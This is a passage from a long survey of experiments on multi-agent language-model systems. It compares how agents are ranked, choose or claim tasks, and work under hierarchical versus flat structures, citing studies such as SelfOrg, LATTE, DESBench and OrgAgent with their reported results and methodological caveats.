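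An agent's rank in this system is in effect its chance of being called, which can rise or fall at every step. The coordinator's position never changes. The reward goes to the whole sequence of calls, so an agent that did nothing useful in a successful sequence still gets some of the credit. The coordinator needs many graded tasks to correct these mistakes.

### Routing messages from high scorers to low scorers

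Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, rank agents without training, ratings or a separate judge. Their method, SelfOrg, starts with every agent answering the question alone. A small model then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar lists. If rₙ is the embedding of agent n's answer and r̄ is the average embedding of all N answers, the agent's contribution score is

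ψₙ = cos(rₙ, r̄), where r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so an agent scores highly if its answer resembles the group's average.

The software draws a link from one agent to another if their answers are similar enough and the first has the higher score. In the next round the agents answer again, from most to least influential, and each sees the new answers of the agents with links to it. The most influential agent starts from the best answer of the previous round. The software then scores everyone again and redraws the links, so an agent that led one round may follow in the next. At the end it averages the answers, giving more weight to high scorers, and returns the existing answer closest to that average. Two rounds are usually enough.

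Tastan and colleagues present the score as an approximation of the Shapley value that needs less computation. The Shapley value, described earlier, credits each member with the average of what it adds. Calculating it exactly for N agents would require evaluating 2ᴺ groups, while their method computes one score per agent. But even the exact Shapley value would measure agreement here, because they define a group's value as the similarity between its average answer and everyone's average answer.

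The method is meant mainly for weak models, which rarely find the right answer and need help to recognise it. In one test, the chance that an agent solved a problem rose from 49 to 69 per cent when it saw the top scorer's answer. Tastan and colleagues report that the method brings significant gains with weak models, where earlier methods fail, and performs robustly with strong ones. Strong models have less to gain because each agent is often right alone.

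### When a score rewards agreement

A score based on similarity can't tell a correct answer from a popular mistake. Suppose that two of five agents are right, that identical answers have identical embeddings, and that different answers are at right angles. The scores then depend on how the other three agents go wrong:

| The three wrong agents | Score of each correct agent | Score of each wrong agent |
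|---|---|---|
| All give different answers | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| All give the same answer | 0.55 | 0.83 |

In the first case, the two correct agents lead the next round despite being a minority. In the second, the incorrect agents lead, and SelfOrg would return their answer if no agent changed its response.

Tastan and colleagues argue that the first case is more typical, because there are many ways to be wrong. If an agent is right with probability p and gives wrong answer k with probability pₖ, two independent agents agree on the right answer with probability p² and on a wrong one with probability Σpₖ². If p is 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, both agents are right 9 per cent of the time and make the same mistake 4.9 per cent of the time. But if p is still 0.3 and one wrong answer has a probability of 0.5, both agents give that answer 25 per cent of the time.

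Adding agents helps in the first situation and hurts in the second. With p at 0.3, at least two of five agents are right 47 per cent of the time, and at least two of ten are right 85 per cent of the time. If the model is most likely to give a particular wrong answer, however, that answer will more reliably be the most common one in a larger group of copies.

Tastan and colleagues support their argument with 100 runs of a small model on one mathematics problem, in which the correct answer kept recurring and the wrong ones were scattered. A single problem can't show how often this pattern holds, and trick questions and common misconceptions are likely exceptions. Embeddings may also miss small but decisive differences, such as a different last digit in two otherwise identical calculations.

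Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness after the agents have seen one another's answers. Grötschla and colleagues describe a run in which three of four agents had correctly worked out how their network was connected. The fourth then announced an incorrect layout, and two of the three adopted it. A similarity score at that point would have given the lowest rank to the only agent that was still right. SelfOrg's first scores avoid this problem because each agent answers alone, but its later scores don't.

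DyLAN's ratings could favour a lone correct answer, because the agents judge what an answer says rather than how many others gave it. This works only if the raters recognise the correct answer, and raters built on the same model may share the majority's mistake. The voting blocs suggest that a label can also affect which answers agents accept.

The trained coordinator has the most direct protection, because its reward during training depends on the quality of the final answer. It can learn to rely on an agent that often disagrees with the others but turns out to be right. However, this training requires tasks that someone can grade, and nothing checks afterward whether the way the coordinator chooses agents still suits the work.

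### Which studies let rank change more than once

Only some of these studies test repeated promotion and demotion:

| Study | What decides an agent's position | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Faulkner and colleagues | Votes on candidates' policies | Every cycle, among four preset candidates |
| Yu and colleagues | Votes on plans and speeches | Once, before the task |
| Grötschla and colleagues | Agreement among neighbours | Once |
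| Del Giudice and colleagues | A three-quarters vote | Once |
| DyLAN | Ratings by other agents | Agents can lose their place but not regain it |
| *Evolving Orchestration* | A trained coordinator | At every step, except for the coordinator |
| Tastan and colleagues | Similarity to the average answer | Every round, usually for two rounds |

Of the four election studies, only the resource game lets agents vote a leader out and later bring it back. Its agents also remember earlier harvests and policies, so a leader's record can affect later votes. But Faulkner and colleagues didn't compare an election every cycle with a single election at the start. So their results can't show whether groups benefited from being able to replace a leader or only from initially choosing a reasonable one.

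SelfOrg also allows repeated changes of rank, but it calculates the scores from scratch for each question, so an agent that gave the best answer to the last question has no advantage on the next. This loses little when the agents are identical copies, but it discards useful information when they are different models.

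## Experiments in which agents choose their own roles and tasks

With elections and scores, the group or its software decides an agent's position. Agents can also pick their own roles or claim tasks. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested how much of this freedom helps, using more than 20,000 runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents.

### Four ways to divide a task

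Dochkina tried eight protocols and reports four of them in detail:

| Protocol | What an agent sees before it acts | Who chooses its role | Model calls for N agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator's plan | The coordinator | One for the plan, then N at once |
| Sequential | The finished work of every earlier agent | The agent, which may also sit out | N, one after another |
| Broadcast | The roles that all the others intend to take | The agent | 2N, in two rounds |
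| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | The agent | N, all at once |

In the invoicing example, the first agent in a Sequential group might change the database. The second reads those changes and picks the price calculation, and the sixth can see that nobody has written the manual. Under Broadcast, three agents might announce that they will do the price calculation, read one another's announcements and all switch to the manual. Under Shared, the agents know only what each of them did on earlier jobs, so they can't see that they are about to pick the same task.

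A separate language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Quality is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25.

| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | Not reported |
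| Shared | 0.503 | Not reported |

The test with 16 agents used tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The pilot also included tasks with conflicting interests and no single right answer. Sequential also beat Coordinator in 16-agent tests with two other models, by 0.829 to 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2 and by 0.800 to 0.713 with GLM-5.

Dochkina concludes that groups do best when only the order of turns is fixed and agents are free to choose their roles, and compares this to a sports draft, in which each team sees all earlier picks before making its own. But the coordinator came second in the pilot, about 25 per cent ahead of the two protocols in which agents chose their roles at the same time, so whether the advice to drop the hierarchy holds depends heavily on what replaces it.

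### Freedom of role or sight of finished work

The Sequential protocol differs from the Coordinator protocol in two ways, because its agents choose their roles and also read finished work. Sorting the pilot results by these two features shows that one combination is missing:

| | Agents read finished work | Agents don't |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose their roles | 0.724 | 0.510 and 0.503 |
| The coordinator assigns roles | Not tested | 0.640 |

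When agents couldn't read finished work, those with free choice did worse than those without it. Agents with free choice did much better when they could read finished work. The pilot is therefore better evidence for letting agents read finished work than for letting them choose roles. Agents with assigned roles that took turns and read one another's work might have matched or beaten the Sequential group. The protocol also put the coordinator at a disadvantage by giving it no chance to read the results and demand revisions.

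The closest thing to a separate test of free choice compared free and fixed roles in groups of eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 per cent higher with free roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored 9.6 per cent lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers that self-organisation requires a capable model and that weaker models need rigid structure.

Yet GLM-5 gained 12.2 per cent when it moved from Coordinator to Sequential, which also let it choose its own roles. If GLM-5 uses that freedom badly, its gain probably came from reading finished work. This is only suggestive, because the two tests differed in group size and other details, but it agrees with the pilot.

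Agents can choose at the same time without clashing. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that wanted the same goal had to settle, without negotiating, which of them would get it. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed in the first round in more than 90 per cent of conflicts. With all seven, they finished sooner on average than under a rule that favoured the lowest-numbered agent, though with two Llama models they still did worse than a simple greedy method without a language model. These agents knew that they were in conflict, whereas agents under Dochkina's Shared protocol had no way of knowing.

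### How far the result reaches

Dochkina's most striking figure, the 44 per cent gap between Sequential and Shared, comes only from the pilot, which used one small model. The gap amounts to about 3.5 points on a scale from 4 to 16. Dochkina compares it with a difference of about 14 per cent between strong models and argues that the protocol matters more than the model. In the test with 16 agents, however, the protocol made a difference of 12 to 14 per cent, and the best model beat the weakest by 9 per cent under Sequential. In another of Dochkina's experiments, the best of four models scored 174 per cent more than the worst.

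The tasks were synthetic, and no person checked the ratings. Dochkina warns that model judges may prefer long answers, which could favour a solution that many agents have extended in turn. The paper also reports no result for a single agent. A chain of agents that each read all earlier work resembles one agent revising its own draft, so a single agent with the same number of calls might have done as well.

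Sequential is also slow. Sixteen agents need 16 consecutive turns, compared with two steps under a coordinator, and 256 agents would need 256 turns. Dochkina suggests splitting the agents into small batches, with the agents in each batch working in parallel after reading the work of earlier batches. Sixteen agents in batches of four would need four steps, but agents in the same batch could again pick the same role.

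### Invented roles, abstention and shallow hierarchies

Agents with free choice rarely settled into fixed roles. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, and 16 Claude agents used 115 in only ten tasks. Dochkina concludes that giving LLM agents fixed roles copies a human limitation, since an agent can change speciality freely. However, Dochkina counted names, and agents with different role names, such as "security analyst" and "security reviewer", may do the same work.

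Agents also abstained when they judged they had little to add. In one experiment, 60 agents contributed nothing under each protocol. The coordinator had excluded all of its 60, while 38 of those under Sequential had withdrawn by choice. Claude agents abstained 8.6 per cent of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8 per cent, which Dochkina takes as a sign that Claude judges its own competence better. But Dochkina also attributes the poor results of weaker models to too much abstention, which doesn't fit GLM-5's low rate.

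In groups of 256, about 45 per cent of the agents sat out. These groups cost 4.6 times as much as groups of 64 and scored 0.967 for quality, compared with 0.964. These were the simplest tasks, on which the smaller groups had left almost no room for improvement.

Dochkina also reports that hierarchies formed spontaneously. Their depth was measured as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another's work. It rose from one level to two as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents, and from 1.22 levels on the simplest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest. A tester that waits for a programmer's code depends on the programmer without taking orders from it, so these figures don't show that any agent gained authority over another.

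### When equals discuss the same question

Dochkina's agents could avoid disagreement by doing different parts of a job, but when all the agents answer the same question, the group has to decide whose answer to trust. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents of equal rank will follow the member that knows most. Four agents each answered a question alone, discussed it for four rounds in random speaking order, and then gave a final answer. The majority answer counted as the team's.

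One set of tests came from research on human groups. In the best known, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and its error is the total number of places by which its ranking differs from NASA's. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it NASA's reasoning. Another test is similar but involves a fire at sea, and in a third the team ranks candidates for student president.

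| Who answered | Moon | Sea | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 15.0 | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| Four experts | 16.2 | 19.1 | 1.8 |
| One expert and three others, who don't know which is the expert | 25.1 | 31.8 | 6.1 |
| One expert and three others, who do know | 25.4 | 30.6 | 4.6 |

Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion itself did little harm. The error rose when the other three members knew less than the expert. Telling them who the expert was made little difference in two of the three exercises, even though the prompt told them to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid averaging. Earlier research cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is.

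The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one transcript, the expert said a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent called these points valid and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more had larger errors (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. In the third, the same tendency was too weak to rule out chance. Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Compromise also had a benefit, because an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

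These exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. A second set of tests used mostly stronger models with real differences in ability, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Best model alone | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
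| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent. They count as the best member whichever agent was right on each question, so the comparison is with the last column. That standard is very high, and lucky guesses raise it. If four agents guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68 per cent of the time. Compared with the best single model, the teams lost 10.5 points on MATH-500 and between half a point and two points on four other benchmarks. With 100 questions, those smaller differences could be due to chance.

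Teams that didn't know who the expert was lost up to 41.1 per cent. The abstract gives this figure for teams that did know, but those teams lost at most 24 per cent and beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. However, the researchers used the correct answers to choose whom to name as the expert for each question, and a team in actual use wouldn't have those answers.

The free discussion thus made the team about as good as its best model on most benchmarks, but used many times as many model calls. The team might do better if one agent had the final word. In the Moon exercise, the expert had only one of four votes under majority voting. If the expert had made the final decision, the team would have matched the expert by definition. But when the best-informed agent changes from question to question, a permanent leader won't ensure that the best-informed agent decides.

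Pappu and colleagues also tested letting agents stay silent in any round. Accuracy rose from 63 to 71 per cent on MATH-500 and changed by three percentage points or less on the other four benchmarks.

### What happens when agents claim tasks

Agents that divide a job by claiming parts of it need to agree on less, but they can interfere with one another's work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming subtasks, either assigning every subtask in advance or letting the agents claim subtasks while exchanging messages.

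| | Assigned in advance | Claimed by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent (median) | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests (median) | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent (median) | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams whose agents claimed their own subtasks were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at once, rewrote one another's finished work, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were done. Their one advantage was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones. The comparison is biased towards assigning subtasks, because the researchers planned the work themselves and already knew which subtasks depended on which. A real coordinator would have to work this out, which takes time and tokens.

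### LATTE: claiming under enforced rules

Several of the same researchers then designed LATTE, short for Language Agent Teams for Task Evolution. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*. One agent, the Lead, coordinates four workers through a shared task graph. Each point in the graph is a task with an owner and a status, and each arrow shows that one task must wait for another. Agents can change the graph only through seven operations:

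| Operation | Who may use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Lead or worker | Adds a task and lists what it depends on |
| Assign | Lead | Gives a waiting task to a worker |
| Claim | Worker | Takes a task that is ready to start |
| Complete | Worker | Marks its own task as done |
| Release | Lead | Removes the owner and makes the task available again |
| Close | Lead | Marks a task as done when its owner hasn't |
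| Verify | Lead | Adds a review of a finished task |

The Lead first draws a rough graph of about four tasks on average. In each round that follows, the software warns the Lead about any worker that has done nothing for four rounds, then lists the tasks that are ready, meaning they have no owner and no unfinished prerequisites. It then activates only the workers that have something to do. It activates the Lead only if the graph has changed, a worker has stalled or the Lead has been idle for a while. The activated agents act in parallel, and the software updates the graph. The job ends when every task is done.

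Suppose the invoicing team uses LATTE. While working on the price calculation, agent B notices that old invoices don't record a currency. It uses Discover to add a task, "convert old invoices", which depends on the database change. Once that change is finished, C and D both try to claim the new task. The software processes C's claim first and sends D an error message.

C then gets stuck. A worker cannot give up a task itself, so C can only tell the Lead that it is blocked, or fall silent until the software flags it. The Lead releases the task and D claims it. D can see the task's description and any files C has changed, but not C's full history, so it may repeat some of C's mistakes. When D marks the task complete, the Lead asks for a review because several later tasks depend on it. Those tasks wait until E has checked the conversion.

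Mieczkowski and colleagues say the Lead accepts or rejects the workers' proposals, but none of the seven operations is for rejecting a proposed task. Workers therefore seem freer to change the job than this description implies.

### What LATTE saved, and why

The researchers compared LATTE with four other structures of five agents each. One was a hierarchy whose lead gave instructions by message, and another was a flat team that also communicated only by message. The third was a static graph, which used LATTE's software, but the Lead assigned every task at the start and nobody could change the plan. The last was MetaGPT, a fixed pipeline of roles from product manager to tester. The teams analysed an unfamiliar dataset, fixed eight planted bugs and extended a software library. They did each task ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2.

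| Structure | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Flat team | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Hierarchy | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Static graph | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

LATTE used about 61 per cent fewer tokens than the hierarchy and 65 per cent fewer than the flat team. It was also more accurate and faster than the flat team, but these differences could be due to chance. Its agents overwrote one another's work 4.3 times per run, compared with 22.8 in the hierarchy and 35.4 in the flat team. The Lead released a task in 36 per cent of runs and asked for a review in 19 per cent.

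LATTE's advantage over the static graph depended on the task. On the library extension, whose parts the agents knew from the start, both scored 40 per cent, although LATTE was faster and cheaper. On the debugging task, LATTE scored 100 per cent and the static graph scored 44 per cent. This fits the idea that a plan agents can change helps most when they discover the work as they go.

The results don't show how much claiming contributed. The static version removed claiming along with new tasks, releases and reviews, and it activated every worker in every round. The hierarchy and the flat team had no task graph. Part of the token saving must come from leaving idle agents switched off, because LATTE's agents were active in 49 per cent of rounds, compared with 80 per cent in the hierarchy and 100 per cent in the flat team. A strict hierarchy could also use the same task graph and leave idle agents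 switched off.

### Claiming without a lead

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed the lead and raised the number of agents to as many as 1,024. Each agent receives the same prompt, which describes the team as equals. An agent announces on a shared board which part it will build, builds it, checks it, merges it into the common program and chooses another. Version-control software detects when a change conflicts with newer work, and the agent must resolve the conflict before merging.

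The teams had six hours to rebuild large programs that they could run but not read. On the five hardest tasks in the ProgramBench benchmark, a single agent passed 19.3 per cent of the tests, 8 agents passed 20.7, 32 passed 26.5 and 128 passed 28.8. On one of these tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the pass rate rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 with 128. Increasing the number of agents eightfold, to 1,024, raised it to 55.1.

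Some agents took on lasting roles that nobody had assigned. In the team of 128, agents chose reviewers with relevant experience and kept going back to them. In the team of 1,024, several became integrators, which merged other agents' code. A worker would ask several integrators for help, take the first valid reply and cancel the other requests. Zhan and colleagues give examples of these patterns but don't report how common they were.

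Some fixed structure remained. The prompt set out the cycle of work, and the agents started one at a time, 30 seconds apart in the first hour and 3 seconds apart after that. Later agents could see what earlier ones had claimed, so the process was a little like the turn-taking in Dochkina's experiment. Agensh's shared board comes from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), where one of two equal workers briefly acts as coordinator. That worker creates the first list of tasks, reserves its own part and publishes the rest, after which both may add and claim work.

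Zhan and colleagues argue that a central coordinator limits the size of a team, but they didn't test a team that had one. Their results show that a flat team can keep improving as it grows, although the coding company Cursor abandoned its own flat design.

### Links that change with experience

The methods so far forget which agents worked well together once a job ends. In *AgentNet*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) keep a record. A new task goes to the agent whose skills match it best. That agent can do the task, pass it on, or split it, do part and pass on the rest. After each task, the software updates the weight w of the link from agent i to agent j:

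new w(i, j) = α × old w(i, j) + (1 − α) × S

S measures how well the task went when i passed it to j, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the past counts. If α is 0.8 and a link's weight starts at 1, three complete failures in a row (S = 0) reduce it to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. If the software cuts links at 0.5, a fourth failure removes this one. The software updates each agent's skill scores in a similar way, and each agent remembers examples of its successful work.

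With three GPT-4o-mini agents, this learning phase raised accuracy from 77.9 to 85 per cent on mathematics problems and from 76 to 86 per cent on reasoning questions. In another test, with five agents, all links started with a weight of 1. After 627 tasks, the weights differed and the agents had different strengths.

The links may contribute little to the gains, because the version without learning also lacked the remembered examples. With DeepSeek-V3, a single agent given worked examples scored 89.3 per cent on the mathematics problems, close to AgentNet's 92.9. When an agent passes on a task in the published algorithm, the software picks the best match from the whole group without checking the links. If it did follow the links, a cut link would carry no more tasks and could never recover.

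### How much fixed structure free choice needs

Each of these designs leaves some choices to the agents and fixes others:

| Design | What agents choose | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Dochkina's Sequential protocol | Their role and whether to take part | The order of turns |
| Pappu and colleagues' discussions | What to argue and whom to believe | The number of rounds and equal votes |
| LATTE | Which tasks to claim or add | The Lead's powers, the waiting rules and one owner per task |
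| Agensh | Tasks, reviewers and routines | The cycle of work and the check before merging |
| AgentNet | Whether to do, split or pass on a task | How the software finds the next agent |

Agents that choose their own roles and tasks seem to need at least an up-to-date view of what others have done or claimed. Dochkina's agents did well with this information and badly when they saw only others' intentions or old records. When agents changed the same files, messages alone were not enough to prevent conflicts, and the designs that worked better used software to settle competing claims or catch conflicting changes. Neither use of software gives one agent authority over another. The case for authority is stronger when agents disagree and one of them knows more, as in the Moon exercise, or when someone has to take a task away from a stalled agent.

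None of these experiments shows that choosing tasks freely is better than receiving them from a coordinator with the same information. Researchers could test this directly in LATTE by disabling Claim and keeping the other six operations.

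## Experiments that compare structures on the same task

LATTE differed from the systems it was compared with in more than its rules about authority. Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of structure by keeping the agents and the task the same and changing only who may give orders, refuse work or exchange messages. Some found that hierarchy helps, while others found that it does harm.

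### A factory under four sets of rules

*When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DESBench, a simulated factory in which LLM agents schedule the work. One agent represents the plant, five represent its areas and twelve represent cells, the small units that contain the machines. Every job is a series of operations, each of which needs a cell. Machines break down, queues fill up, and energy and capacity are limited. An agent acts only when an event, such as a breakdown or a message, requires a decision.

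The machines, jobs and limits are the same in every version. Only the rules about authority change:

| Structure | Who assigns work to a cell | May a cell refuse? | What happens if an assignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The plant agent | No | The plant agent picks another cell |
| Hierarchical | The plant agent picks an area, and the area agent picks a cell | No | The problem goes back up the chain |
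| Heterarchical | Cells bid, and a mediator makes the award | Yes | The mediator tries to settle it first |
| Holonic | The plant and area agents, down the same chain | Yes | The area agent tries its other cells, then turns to the plant agent |

The heterarchical version is a contract net in which cells deal with a mediator instead of with one another.

Suppose a job is waiting for a cell whose machine has just broken down. Under central control, the plant agent can choose any other suitable cell. In the holarchy, the area agent first tries the other cells in its own area. The five areas contain four, three, two, two and one cells, so some area agents have few alternatives or none.

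With GPT-5.4 on a software framework called LangGraph, the averages over 30 runs were:

| Structure | Jobs finished, out of 10 | Length of run | Total lateness | Breaches of limits | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 9.8 | 78.2 | 255.6 | 32.4 | 118 |
| Hierarchical | 9.2 | 66.5 | 156.9 | 57.2 | 115 |
| Heterarchical | 10.0 | 64.4 | 154.0 | 57.7 | 471 |
| Holonic | 2.8 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 5.3 | 90 |

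With bidding, the factory finished every job, 18 per cent sooner than under central control and with 40 per cent less lateness. But the agents exchanged four times as many messages and made nearly three times as many decisions. The hierarchy was almost as fast as bidding and used a quarter of the messages, but it finished fewer jobs. Central control was slow but breached limits much less often than the other two.

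The holarchy's low figures for lateness and breaches are misleading because 93 per cent of its runs stopped early, for instance because the work had deadlocked. Lateness counts only finished jobs, and a factory that does little work breaches few limits. Wang, Yang and colleagues still say the holarchy respects limits best, and attribute this to cautious local agents. With Gemini-3-Flash, however, the holarchy finished 9.0 jobs and breached limits 51 times, about as often per job as the hierarchy and the bidding system did with the same model.

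The number of finished jobs shows how much the holarchy depended on the model:

| Structure | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Hierarchical | 9.2 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Heterarchical | 10.0 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Holonic | 2.8 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that structure usually matters more than the model. This conclusion fits the first three rows better than the last, where changing the model tripled the number of finished jobs. Changing the software framework made little difference.

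The right to refuse work may explain part of this. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash gave similar results where cells had to accept work, and differed most under the two sets of rules that let them refuse. Under bidding, GPT-5.4 needed 471 messages and Gemini-3-Flash needed 245. If GPT-5.4's cells refused more often, bidding would take longer and the holarchy could run out of cells to try. This is a guess, and Qwen-3.5 doesn't fit it well, because its bidding took only 243 messages but its holarchy still failed.

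Wang, Yang and colleagues report that central control gave the most consistent results across the three models, but that its results became considerably worse as the scheduling problems got harder.

### A manager's power to send work back

The four sets of rules in DESBench differ in several ways at once. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tried to change a single authority link. In their experiment at Leiden University, teams of agents wrote business reports about laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. A Researcher collected the material, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer produced the report and a Critic checked its claims with a search tool. Each agent read all earlier work on a shared board.

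The fifth agent is the Manager. In the hierarchical team, it can reject any agent's work and make that agent revise it, up to twice per report. In the flat team, it passes the work along and can only comment. Each team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, and the same model played each role in both teams. Five models then scored every report from 1 to 5.

The flat team's reports scored higher on usefulness (d = 0.42) and on clarity of writing (d = 0.34), where d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For usefulness, the flat team averaged 4.715 and the hierarchical team 4.621 on a five-point scale. This difference of 0.094 is small but fairly consistent. The differences had a standard deviation of about 0.225, so if they follow a normal distribution, the flat report is the more useful one in about two thirds of pairs.

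The hierarchical team also used 51.5 per cent more tokens and took 34 per cent longer, without doing better on any measure of quality.

Agachan and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out each of the five judges in turn. The result for usefulness held every time, but the result for clarity sometimes lost statistical significance. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written each one. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance, and they disagreed with each other. One chose it 14 times out of 20 and the other 7 times out of 19.

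### Whether revision caused the loss

Agachan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to revision, and their best evidence is the Writer's successive drafts. The hierarchical team's first draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". In the 31 runs in which the Writer revised, the second draft typically kept 88 per cent of the first, but was 38 words longer and had about two more hedging words per 1,000. The Writer apparently responded to criticism by softening and adding to its text, without rethinking the analysis.

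The final hierarchical reports contained 53 per cent more hedging words than the flat ones. But that is fewer than two extra words in a report of about 1,040, so hedging alone probably doesn't explain the lower scores. Agachan and colleagues compared the drafts' wording, not the judges' scores for them, so the loss of quality between drafts is only an inference.

They also found that clarity fell by 0.14 points for each time the Manager sent work back. This is weaker evidence, because a manager is more likely to return poor work. The estimate also halves if we exclude the three runs in which the Manager asked for a third revision and the software blocked it. In the 11 runs in which the Manager never used its power, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

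The flat team never revised anything, so the experiment compares revision on a manager's orders with no revision. A request for revision from an equal might have done the same harm. The two Managers also differed in what they read as well as in their authority. One had a prompt that gave it "absolute authority" and read the whole board, while the other read only the latest piece of work.

### Work that a manager can verify

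The laptop's specifications were the one part of the Leiden reports that anyone could check. The agents got all of them right in 85 of 86 reports, so a manager had almost nothing to correct. Agachan and colleagues conclude from this and other experiments that a manager should have the power to send work back only if it can verify the work.

In the invoicing example, a coordinator can run the tests on the price calculation and return it to the worker with the cases that failed. The worker then knows what to fix and when it has succeeded. If the coordinator only says that the manual is unclear, the worker may respond as the Writer did, by adding qualifications.

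The Leiden experiment supports only half of this rule. It shows that opinions can do harm, but it could not test whether authority helps when a manager can verify, because the teams' specifications were near-perfect. For evidence that it does, Agachan and colleagues rely largely on *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that built DESBench.

OrgAgent organises agents like a company. Three executives decide which kind of specialist drafts the answer and how much review it gets. That specialist writes a draft, and a reviewer and another specialist may help improve it. Finally, one agent writes the answer in the required form and another checks only the format. In the flat version, all of these agents except the format checker discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

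The tests came from three benchmarks. Questions in MuSiQue require facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about a single passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. MuSR contains questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries.

| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
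| | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |

The hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46 to 79 per cent fewer tokens. It still used at least four times as many tokens as a single agent.

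Part of the hierarchy's gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from declining to answer questions that had no answer. It did so 19 to 37 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for the flat team. With GPT-5 mini, this can account for at most 20 of the 35 points gained.

Some of the hierarchy's advantage may also come from shorter answers rather than from authority. MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 are scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. A correct two-word answer inside a ten-word sentence scores only 33 per cent. GPT-5 mini's 31 per cent on a test of reading a short passage is suspiciously low, and the hierarchy's separate step for writing the final answer may have raised scores by removing surplus words.

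MuSR questions also have an answer key, yet the flat team won with two of the three models. The agents don't see the key, so "checkable" should mean that they can check an answer during the work. A reviewer can look for the answer to a SQuAD question in the passage, but on MuSR it has to argue a suspect's guilt from scattered clues. The benefit of a manager may thus depend on how easily it can check an answer. Three benchmarks are too few to establish this, but *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Flat teams did better than hierarchical ones on four tests of common sense and social reasoning, where answers are often matters of judgement.

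### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

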